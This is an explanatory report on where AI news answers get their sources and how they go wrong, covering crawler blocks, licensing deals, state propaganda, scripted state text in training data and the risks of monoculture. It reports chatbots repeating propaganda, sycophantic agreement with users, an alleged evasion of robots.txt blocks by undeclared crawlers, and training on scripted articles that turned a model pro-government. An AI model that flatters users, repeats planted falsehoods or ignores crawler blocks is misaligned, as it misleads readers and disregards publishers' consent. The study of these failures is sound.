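An outlet's name may also matter after the model has retrieved the pages. Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Media Source Matters More Than Content* that models could identify an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but struggled to do so from the text of its articles.

Blocking explains much of the BBC's absence. The BBC lists the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt, which works only if the crawlers' owners respect it. OpenAI appears to comply. Publishers could also withhold their pages from Gemini without affecting their place in Google search, but when IPPR ran its test they couldn't do the same for AI Overviews, which cited the BBC heavily. Perplexity cited it too, despite the block. The internet company Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared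 crawlers to get round such blocks. Perplexity says it respects robots.txt and has changed its agreements with outside crawling companies to make sure they do too. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that Grok also links to the BBC often because its crawling is looser, not because its search engine is better.

Roughly 75% of the publishers sampled in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. But OpenAI uses separate crawlers to collect training text and to fetch pages for search, so a publisher that blocks only the training crawler can still appear in ChatGPT's links.

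**Licensing deals** can work in the opposite direction. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) describes news sites that block all the popular AI crawlers except that of a company that pays them. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with public OpenAI agreements and found that GPT-4o mini ranked them higher than the other systems did and gave them a larger share of its links. In Yang's data, four outlets that had already signed with OpenAI (the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, *Axios* and *Time*) received 29.8% of OpenAI's news citations.

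That doesn't prove that OpenAI favours its partners on purpose. A deal may give the search tool full access to articles that would otherwise be blocked or behind a paywall, and OpenAI has mostly signed well-known outlets that might rank highly anyway. The *Guardian* announced its agreement with OpenAI in February 2025 but received only 0.6% of OpenAI's news citations in Yang's data from that spring. By the autumn it was ChatGPT's top source in the IPPR test. British questions account for some of the difference, but IPPR warns that an assistant's sources can change overnight.

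**Language and place** also affect which outlets AI answers cite. Outlets that publish in English make up 26.8% of the news sites in Carragher and Carley's Ahrefs data and receive 40.1% of the visits, but 61.9% of the citations. Much of that gap comes from the English-language questions. But in the February test, most questions were in other languages, and nine of the ten most cited sites were mainly in English. The weak Hindi results fit the same pattern.

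Outlets that publish in English can still be missing from AI answers about their own country. *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows* (Meade, 2026) reports a University of Sydney finding that only about a fifth of Copilot's answers to news prompts linked to Australian media. American and European outlets dominated the rest.

Within a country, AI models tend to favour the best-known national outlets. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) asked four companies' models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with search switched off, and counted which outlets the models named or recommended. Three national organisations, CBC News, the *Globe and Mail* and CTV News, received 63% of the 6,845 recommendations. The *Toronto Star* got 133 and the *Montreal Gazette* three, while the regional papers in Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver were almost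 absent. Most of these recommendations came from Claude, which tends to suggest a few familiar outlets when it doesn't know the answer, so the figures are better evidence of which names a model has learned than of what its searches return.

The audit also tested 140 Canadian articles with search on. The models covered at least part of the distinctive reporting in 64% of answers about articles from paywalled outlets and 70% for free ones. They could often cover the paywalled articles because they found the same story elsewhere. An outlet that breaks a story can therefore lose the citation to a free site that repeated it.

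## False, partisan and state-run sources in AI answers

When an assistant cites a free page instead of a paywalled story, the page usually comes from an ordinary news site. Sometimes a government funds it, or a program wrote it to carry advertisements. State-funded and machine-written pages can affect an answer both when a company trains the model and when the product searches the web.

### How bad sources reach an answer

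Wording that thousands of pages share affects a model more in training than wording that appears once. A government that makes every newspaper print the same article therefore influences the model more than a lone critic does. Readers can't see this influence because answers don't link to the training text.

Search is most likely to return bad pages about a claim when few good ones exist, a gap researchers call a data void. Suppose someone invents a story that the council is closing the swimming pool because it has secretly sold the land. For the first few days, only pages spreading the story mention a sale, since no reporter has had a reason to deny it, so even a perfect ranking would put them at the top. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had covered, but only 76% of the others,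 according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda*. Fact-checkers tend to pick prominent stories, which reporters also cover, so the fact-checks may not account for the whole difference.

AI summarisers may also be unable to access good pages. Reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, according to research cited in *Synthetic Sources?*. State-run outlets often have no paywall, partly because they are under less financial pressure than commercial ones.

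Some publishers also produce pages mainly for machines to find. A Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites for reliability, believes the network aims to influence chatbots more than to persuade readers directly. The articles probably have the most effect in a data void, where few other sources cover the topic.

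### Thirty questions built on propaganda

The comparison that Huo described tested how well chatbots and search engines handle such falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) explains how the American broadcaster and NewsGuard ran it. They started with 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question, such as whether the event had happened, and a leading question that assumed it had. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so the leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

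In mid-July the researchers put the 30 questions to the six chatbots that Americans use most, all with web access, and to four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex). NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a debunking if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of these was "muddled", and one that did none was a complete failure.

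The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods. Of their 180 answers, 12 (7%) failed completely and about 33 were muddled. Search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results, or 15%. The test was fairly lenient towards search engines, because a page failed only if all its relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. A hurried reader might still have clicked on a bad link on a page that passed.

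The gap between chatbots and search engines is uncertain. Few Americans use Yandex, and if it produced many of the 18 failures, the other three engines did better than the total implies. All the answers also concern only 15 stories, so a few unusual ones could explain much of the eight-point difference.

AI summaries on search pages debunked most of the falsehoods, but they left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed, and DuckDuckGo's results fell in between. The average therefore understates how well Google's summaries did, and far more people see those. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

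All six chatbots corrected the question about the monastery, whereas GPT-5 had accepted 64% of the false premises in the February experiment. Newer models may explain some of the difference. The falsehoods also differ, because a propaganda story about a famous building attracts denials and fact-checks, unlike a small factual error in a question.

An AI answer can mislead even when it includes a caveat. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never published it. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end.

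Google objected that many of the answers NPR counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. The second point is fair, so the 7% figure is not an error rate for ordinary news questions.

### Why NewsGuard's own audits look worse

NewsGuard had reported much worse results in earlier audits. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims in 35% of their replies in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, because they had gained web search.

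Part of the increase came from the tools refusing far fewer questions. Assuming every reply repeated the claim, debunked it or declined to answer, the share that debunked it also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among replies that did answer, the share repeating the claim rose from 26% to 35%. The tools did get worse by that measure, but by much less than in the headline figure.

In a newer audit, Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of their English replies. That is more than three times NPR's 7%, though NPR collected its answers at about the same time. Several differences in method probably explain most of the gap:

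| | NPR and NewsGuard | Lin and Blachez |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods | 15, from Russia, China and Iran | 10, all pro-China, half of them about Taiwan |
| Chatbots | The six most used in the US | Those six and five others, including DeepSeek and Mistral |
| Questions behind the percentage | Neutral and leading | Neutral and leading |
| What counts | Answers that never challenged the falsehood | Answers that gave false information |

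If NPR's muddled answers counted as failures, its figure would be about 25%, almost the same as the 24%. The results also depend on which chatbots are tested. Across English and Mandarin, ChatGPT gave false information 13% of the time and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek did so 40% of the time. The audit's list of products also includes Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which newer models had replaced long before, so either the labels are out of date or some of the scores are for old models.

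NewsGuard's audits also use a third type of prompt, written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. Lin and Blachez exclude those prompts from the 24%. Any figure that includes them mixes two risks, because a chatbot that writes propaganda on request may still answer an ordinary reader correctly. NewsGuard benefits commercially from concern about misinformation, but it publishes enough detail about its prompts and scoring for others to see what the percentages measure.

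### State media in the training text

Governments can influence AI answers without targeting AI. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripted articles. The researchers compared these articles, and others from a state-backed study app, with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state material. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

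Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web, so a developer that removed state media sites from its training text would still keep most of the wording.

The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, which its developer lets outsiders modify, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, and ordinary Chinese web text had the weakest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

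Outsiders can't retrain commercial models in this way, so Waight and colleagues compared the models' answers in two languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. On questions about Chinese politics, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On other subjects, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. The pattern also held for real users' questions.

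The researchers also looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about its government were in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and people writing in a national language may simply be kinder to their country. State influence is a more convincing explanation for China than for the other countries, because the Llama experiment shows that scripted text can produce the effect.

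The commercial models in the study are old, but Messing, a co-author, reran the main tests on current models and found that every one still gave more pro-government answers about Chinese politics in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed distinctive phrases from state media from memory much more often. A favourable answer is not necessarily false, and these tests did not measure how often the answers were untrue.

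### Which links come back in Mandarin and Russian

Language also affects which sources a search returns. In the audit by Lin and Blachez, 24% of English replies and 33% of Mandarin replies contained false information. When asked in English, Mistral's assistant found no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but when asked in Mandarin, it confirmed the story and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. Stock phrases from Chinese propaganda appeared in 18% of Mandarin replies and 7% of English ones.

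Eight of the 11 chatbots did worse in Mandarin, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. The subject seems to matter more than the language:

| False claims about | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |

Switching to Mandarin raised the figure by five points for Taiwan and ten for the West. Taiwan's figure was higher than the West's by 18 points in English and 13 in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media report little of Taiwan's local news, so Chinese state outlets fill the gap. Each group had only five claims, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they are consistent with a data void.

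Carragher and Carley found that when people in a country asked questions in its own language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with a similar share of visits. State-controlled media received 16.7% of the citations to a country's outlets when the question was in the local language and 6.0% when it was in English. Russia and China account for most of this. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media.

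The figure of 1.65 arises because the systems under-cited commercial news, possibly because of paywalls and blocked crawlers. State outlets' share of citations was 1.01 times their share of visits, almost exactly what their popularity would predict. For comparable commercial outlets, the ratio was only 0.61.

The result is also fragile. It rests on 2,961 citations in 16 countries, and a separate test that weighted countries equally found no clear preference for state media. In the much larger set of English questions, no system cited state-controlled outlets significantly more than expected from the number of visits those outlets receive.

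Citation counts can overstate the problem. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers about global conflicts. But an answer may link to an Iranian state agency to report or debunk what Iran's government has said. In the NPR test, AI answers cited state media about as often as search results linked to it. For Claude, however, state media appeared more often in the answers that failed to debunk a falsehood.

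### Partisan outlets

Most existing evidence on partisan sources concerns the political lean of mainstream outlets. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that when models with web search checked claims, nearly 99% of the sources they cited were generally credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but the mix leaned left. The fact-checking site PolitiFact was cited most, followed by outlets such as the Associated Press and CNN. Models naturally turn to fact-checkers when asked to check a claim, so the mix may differ for other questions.

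Broader audits report more failures because a credible source can still give a voter a one-sided account. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that four leading chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. The remaining failures come from judgements about balance and sourcing, on which fair-minded graders can disagree. Forum AI, the company behind the study, used more than 3,100 questions. The study is probably the same project as *NewsBench*, so it adds little independent evidence on accuracy.

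### Pages written by machines

AI answers sometimes cite pages written by AI. *Synthetic Sources?* also collected the 26,266 pages cited by the four assistants it studied. It could extract the text of 19,154 and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classed about 16% of these pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

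The true share may be higher. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 texts written by people, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it misses the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited and wrongly flags no human-written ones, the share is about 23% (0.16 ÷ 0.69). However, people may have written some of the 105 articles, in which case Pangram missed fewer.

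AI-written pages can be accurate, and the study didn't check whether these were. The 25 most cited sites supplied only 2.9% of them. Few of those sites were news outlets, so the 16% figure is weak evidence of how often AI-written pages appear in answers about the day's events. Readers may mistake two links for independent confirmation when both pages are rewrites of the same text.

### Compared with a search engine or a social feed

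The NPR test favours chatbots over search engines for English speakers. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots sometimes find evidence he would have missed, as when the only debunking of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish. He now often starts with them on unfamiliar subjects, and he gets better answers by asking them to look at the evidence again. The case for AI answers is weaker for people who only read the summary at the top of a results page, especially on Bing.

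Neither NPR nor NewsGuard tested social media, though all 15 of the NPR stories had spread there. Someone who sees the monastery story in a feed and asks a chatbot about it will probably get a correction, but people who believe the story may never ask. Replacing a feed with a chatbot should reduce how many falsehoods people come across by chance, since a chatbot mostly answers what they ask, but nobody seems to have measured this.

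Chatbots look less reliable in Mandarin, and their links in Russian lean further towards state media. This doesn't show that they are worse than the alternatives, because a Mandarin search engine draws on the same web, and Lin and Blachez did not test one. But a search results page at least shows Xinhua's name beside its headline, while a sentence that a model writes from its training text may show no source, so readers who would distrust the source can't tell where the claim came from.

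## What happens when many people read the same summary

A false answer does limited harm if one person reads it and a neighbour has read something else, because they may discover the difference when they talk. If both got the answer from the same product, talking gives neither a reason to doubt it. Researchers call it monoculture when many people or institutions rely on the same system. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field is planted with the same crop.

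### The argument from hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argued that monoculture can do harm even without a shock such as a crop disease. They imagined two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate than either firm's recruiters. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. If both use the vendor's ranking, the second firm hires the next person on the list the first firm used, whereas if each makes its own, the second firm chooses from an independent ranking.

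Suppose a committee has ranked the candidates, hired the top one and needs one more person. It can hire the second person on its list or rank the remaining candidates again from scratch. Under some plausible assumptions about how rankings go wrong, ranking again leads to a better hire on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under similar assumptions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that two firms would both rationally choose, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it.

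Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the definition of monoculture to cover similar systems, such as those with the same training data. They were concerned about the people a system judges, for example an applicant whom every employer's software rejects. Their measure divides the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share expected if the systems failed independently, so a result above 1 means the systems fail the same people more often than chance would predict. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised the figure. Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects, depending on how it was adapted.

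The hiring result doesn't apply neatly to news, because only one firm can hire a given candidate, while many people can learn the same fact. Two other parts of the argument do apply. Readers who rely on one source can all be wrong at once, and a single system's judgement about which stories matter replaces the judgement of many editors.

### Facts, topics, framing and opinions

People who read the same summary can become alike in four ways. Suppose everyone in the town with the closing swimming pool asks one assistant for local news. They may all learn the same facts, such as the closing date. They may all hear about the same topics, such as the pool, and miss others, such as a planned bus depot. They may all see the same framing, with the pool described as a budget problem rather than a children's health problem. They may also come to hold the same opinion of the council.

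Agreement on facts is good when the facts are right, and a town needs some shared topics to have a public argument. Shared framing is harder to notice because each reader sees only one version. Agreement in opinion might result from shared facts, topics or framing, or from persuasion. Evidence about one of these four kinds of agreement is therefore weak evidence about the others. A study can find that AI models all mention the same policies without showing that anyone has changed their mind.

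### One million readers

Suppose a million people ask about the same event and each source is wrong 5% of the time. The expected number of misinformed people is 50,000 whether they all rely on one source or split evenly among 20 sources that make mistakes independently.

The difference lies in how far the result strays from that average, which the standard deviation measures. With an error rate of *p*, it is

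one source: 1,000,000 × √(p(1 − p)) ≈ 218,000

20 independent sources: 50,000 × √(20 × p(1 − p)) ≈ 49,000

If everyone reads the same source and it is wrong on 5% of questions, everyone is misinformed on those questions and nobody is on the rest. If readers are split evenly among 20 independent sources with the same error rate, then on about 64% of questions at least some readers are misinformed, but the chance that most are misinformed on any given question is about one in two billion.

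A mistake that hurts only the person who believes it, such as a wrong opening time for a museum, does the same harm on average whether people share one source or use separate ones. But a shared source is much more dangerous when the harm depends on what a majority believes, as it may in an election.

Real readers fall somewhere in between. Few rely mainly on AI for news, and people who use the same assistant don't always get the same answer. The single-source case fits best when people read identical text, such as when Google shows one summary to everyone who types a popular query.

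Separate sources also help less if they tend to be wrong about the same things. If the errors of any two of the 20 sources have a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation rises from 49,000 to about 172,000. The 20 sources then spread the risk about as well as 1.6 independent ones.

### What a second opinion is worth

The same problem affects a careful reader who checks one assistant's answer with another. If both have an error rate of *p* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both are wrong is

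p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two assistants each have a 5% error rate, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25% when the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0, and 3.1% when *r* is 0.6. If the first assistant is wrong, the chance that the second is also wrong is 5% when *r* is 0 and 62% when *r* is 0.6.

Readers can notice a problem when two assistants give different wrong answers, so it also matters whether assistants make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on multiple-choice exam questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher among models from the same company, and also among accurate models from different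 companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

This 60% is a different quantity from the correlation of 0.6, which is only an illustration, but the two can be combined. Suppose a reader gets the same answer from two assistants. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, the chance that the shared answer is wrong would be about 0.1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the chance is about 2%. Checking a second assistant is still worthwhile, since 2% is better than the 5% for one assistant alone, but it reduces the risk far less than the reader probably thinks.

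Polling more models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The comparison favours the best model because it was picked after the results were known, and weaker models lowered the vote's accuracy. Still, if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

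Shared mistakes also affect audits that use AI graders. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes.

### Hard questions or similar models?

Two models may both get a question wrong because it is hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues used, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

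That doesn't settle the matter, because the only way to estimate a question's difficulty here is to count how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a weakness, the questions it affects will look hard and the shared errors will look normal. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models. The models' errors seemed unrelated until the researchers added other companies' models, which got different questions wrong. A study of nearly identical models can therefore miss the monoculture.

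The reason two models tend to be wrong together doesn't affect the chance that both are wrong, but it does affect what a reader comparing their answers can do about it. If the models share a blind spot, a newspaper may have the right answer. If the question is hard for everyone, for instance because officials have released conflicting death tolls, the newspaper may be wrong too.

Exam questions are also a poor stand-in for news, where the models mostly depend on search. The closest evidence comes from the February test on BBC stories, in which Suzgun and colleagues found similar wrong details in answers to Hindi questions from all four companies' models. They attribute this to a common weakness in searching for Hindi pages. They didn't report a correlation between the models' errors, so the 3.1% can't be checked against news answers. The assistants draw on different outlets, which should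 make their mistakes less alike, though several outlets may have copied the same mistaken report.

### What a shared source makes easier

A single source is easier to correct than 20. When Microsoft stopped showing Bing's summaries for the questions on which they had failed NPR's propaganda test, the change covered everyone who asked those questions later. With 20 independent sources, someone would have to find and correct an average of one mistake per question, and each correction would reach only a twentieth of the readers.

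A mistake in a summary that many people read can be harder to find, because no other source contradicts it. A correction also reaches only future readers. An assistant could notify people who had already received the wrong answer, but a company would have to build that feature and record who had received which answer.

People have long got their news from shared sources. Newspapers print reports from agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press (AP), often word for word, and in the 1960s and 1970s most Americans who watched national television news chose among three networks. Sharing sources has advantages. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) treats the AP's call of the 2024 presidential race for Donald Trump as the moment when the result was publicly settled. Election night might be worse if 20 equally trusted organisations announced winners at different times.

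News agencies differ from AI summarisers in ways that limit the damage from a mistake. Unlike most AI answers, agency reports are public, so rivals and the people named in them can spot an error. Editors at each paper can read a report before printing it, and a correction goes to every subscriber the same way the report did. The agencies also employ reporters, while a summariser depends on other people's reporting.

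Research on agenda-setting has found that the prominence news media give a subject influences how important the public thinks it is. The internet spread that influence among search engines, social media and many small publishers. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) argue in *Narrowing the Horizon* that a few language models could concentrate it again, this time in private companies.

### Which topics disappear from AI text

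Peter and colleagues tested whether models narrow the range of topics, using solutions to climate change as their main example. In eight families of models, they compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained models, which have had further training to make them more helpful, accurate and safe. People normally talk to post-trained models. The researchers gave every model 64 versions of one request, such as asking for the best concrete solution to the climate crisis in a sentence, and repeated each version 50 times. Another model extracted the key terms from the 92,800 answers, which the researchers sorted into 48 topics, partly by hand.

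Post-training made the answers less varied, and larger post-trained models varied even less. Mentions of renewable energy increased most. The odds that an answer mentioned it were about 45 times as high in large post-trained models as in the base models (a log-odds increase of 3.8). An increase of that size would take a topic from 10% of answers to about 83%. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became rarer.

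Four cheaper commercial models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5 Nano, mostly followed the same pattern. They mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more than the older models did, but they still almost never mentioned social or economic change.

The researchers repeated the test with poverty and homelessness:

| Topic | Change in log-odds | Odds of a mention |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | +3.3 | About 27 times as high |
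| Retraining workers | +2.4 | About 11 times as high |
| Reform of landlords' practices | −3.1 | About a 22nd as high |
| Pension reform | −3.3 | About a 27th as high |

These shifts in the choice of topics are large and go in a similar direction across companies. But a request for the best solution in one sentence almost forces a model to leave things out. Renewable energy may also deserve its place, since an answer that gave every proposal equal space would be worse for many purposes. The models also answered without search, so the results show what they tend to mention when they have no retrieved text to work from. A summariser that has just retrieved an article about landlords will probably mention landlords. The tendency could still affect which parts of a long article a short summary keeps, but Peter and colleagues have not tested this.

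They also cite Wright and colleagues (2026), who made a comparison closer to the choice a reader faces and found that the answers of 27 models contained a narrower set of claims than even basic web searches did.

Asking the commercial models to brainstorm before answering brought back some of the lost topics but pushed out others, such as clean transport. ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, stayed closest to the base models' range. Peter and colleagues take this as support for having many specialised models instead of a few general ones. However, ClimateGPT is only one model on one subject, and it also left out some topics.

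### What the critics of the monoculture argument say

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less harmful than its opponents think. Their paper is the most thorough criticism of the opponents' case, in a debate that Raghavan helped to start.

They reject the claim that a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. If 90 firms each have one job and 100 people apply, ten people will be left without a job whichever algorithms the firms use. They accept that this argument fails when the number of people who can be chosen isn't fixed. One actor could win every film award, for example, and a shared ranking would make that more likely. News is more like the awards, because every summary can lead with the same story and leave out the same stories.

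Suppose a day produces 100 stories and 20 editors each pick ten at random. About 88 stories would reach somebody, compared with ten if everyone used the same list. Real editors agree far more than random pickers, so the loss from sharing one list would be much smaller, but some of the stories that only one editor would have picked would reach nobody.

Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit such effects, because people would stop watching an awards show that always copied the previous one. Newspapers face similar pressure to carry what their rivals lack. This pressure seems weaker for AI summarisers, whose users showed no clear preference for better or different sources when they compared answers.

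Another criticism is that one system can pool many judgements. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. A single ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates produced the best hires, separate rankings came close behind, and a shared ranking based on one estimate did worst. Similarly, an AI summary drawn from 20 good outlets might be more accurate than any one of them. If pooling cut the error rate from 5% to 2%, an average of 20,000 people in a million who shared one source would be misinformed, instead of 50,000. The source would still mislead everyone on the rare days it was wrong, so the standard deviation would be 140,000. In practice, an AI answer tends to cite only a few pages, which may repeat one another, so it pools much less than this.

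Hedden and Raghavan also point out that human decision-makers make correlated errors, because they share a culture and use the same information. Comparing AI with 20 perfectly independent newspapers therefore makes the newspapers look better than they are. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a theoretical paper on hiring, puts an upper limit on the loss when firms can choose whether to follow shared advice. It concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in such a market.

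They are most persuaded by the objection that a shared system may stop exploring. They illustrate it with two slot machines whose payouts nobody knows. If everyone sees the same record and always plays the machine that has paid best so far, an unlucky start can make them all abandon the better machine. Several groups with separate records are more likely to find out which is better, because one of them will probably keep playing it. An AI summariser could make the same mistake by never again using a small outlet that its search ranked low at first. Large platforms reduce the risk by trying out lower-ranked results, and a minority of users who ignore the recommendations can also help.

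### The opposite worry

Some people fear that AI will make readers less alike. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* describes two ways this could happen. Chatbots tend to agree with what a user already believes, which is called sycophancy, and they can adapt the news to each person's interests. The public would then lose the shared information that public debate needs.

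Companies may have a commercial reason to allow this. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people talk to assistants with assigned opinions. Participants preferred assistants that shared their views and rated them more trustworthy, competent and persuasive.

But agreeable advice doesn't necessarily push people apart. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money, forecasting share prices and judging public policies. Participants first stated which way they leaned. Some then decided alone, while others first chatted with either an ordinary AI model or one told to be more sycophantic.

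The ordinary model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic model brought people together less, but it still left them no further apart than when they decided alone.

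Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the arguments and discounted the flattery. Accuracy on the tasks with a correct answer improved slightly, which fits this explanation. But the narrowing was at least marginally significant in only 10 of the 30 tasks, and none of the tasks involved following the news for months. The experiment is good evidence that sycophancy doesn't always divide people, but weaker evidence that AI news will unite them.

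Simulations can produce either outcome, depending on what their designers assume. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates a network where 60% of users adopt AI. Average opinion always moves in the direction of the AI's bias, and it moves most when the two sides are almost equal and the AI favours the smaller one. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), models personalised to agree or disagree with the user have the most influence, and neutral models have the least. Neutral models have more influence in groups whose members already think alike, possibly because they introduce a view that nobody else there holds.

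### How to tell the two worries apart

If AI makes people more alike, users on the left and right who ask the same question should get much the same text, and their knowledge and views should move closer together the more they use it. A company's update to its model should also shift many users' views at once. If AI splits the public, answers should vary with the data the product has about the user, and the gap between left and right should grow with use.

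Readers might all hear about the same ten stories while each gets an opinion about them that they find agreeable. People might also divide by which assistant they use, because different assistants draw on different outlets. That would be a new kind of split, since it would depend on the app someone had installed rather than their politics.

Zu analysed 4.3 million public conversations with AI models from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9%. Users mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and only a small minority of the political exchanges contained an explicit opinion. A chatbot can't easily flatter a view that the user hasn't expressed, unless it remembers earlier chats or guesses the view. This suggests that the choice of facts and topics matters more often than sycophancy does. Events can quickly change how often each matters, though. After the AP called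 the 2024 election, Americans' political messages became more opinionated and more extreme, with no similar change elsewhere. The conversations come from people who agreed to release them, used a site for comparing models or shared a link, so they don't represent all users.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for a loss of variety in some of the same data. They suspect a feedback loop in which a model learns from its users, repeats their views to them and then learns from them again, while the users mistake their own opinions for independent confirmation. In their mathematical version, *N* is the number of users plus the assistant, λ₁ is the weight the assistant gives each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the assistant's. The group settles on a false belief if

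(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The formula leaves out fact-checkers and other outside influences, and a news summariser takes most of its material from web pages, not from its users' opinions.

In the real conversations, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new GPT versions came out and stayed lower, though in some cases variety increased over time. The drops are consistent with the loop, but they may also have happened because a new version attracted different users or made certain tasks more popular. ChatGPT messages are also an imperfect guide to what people believe, and most have nothing to do with news.

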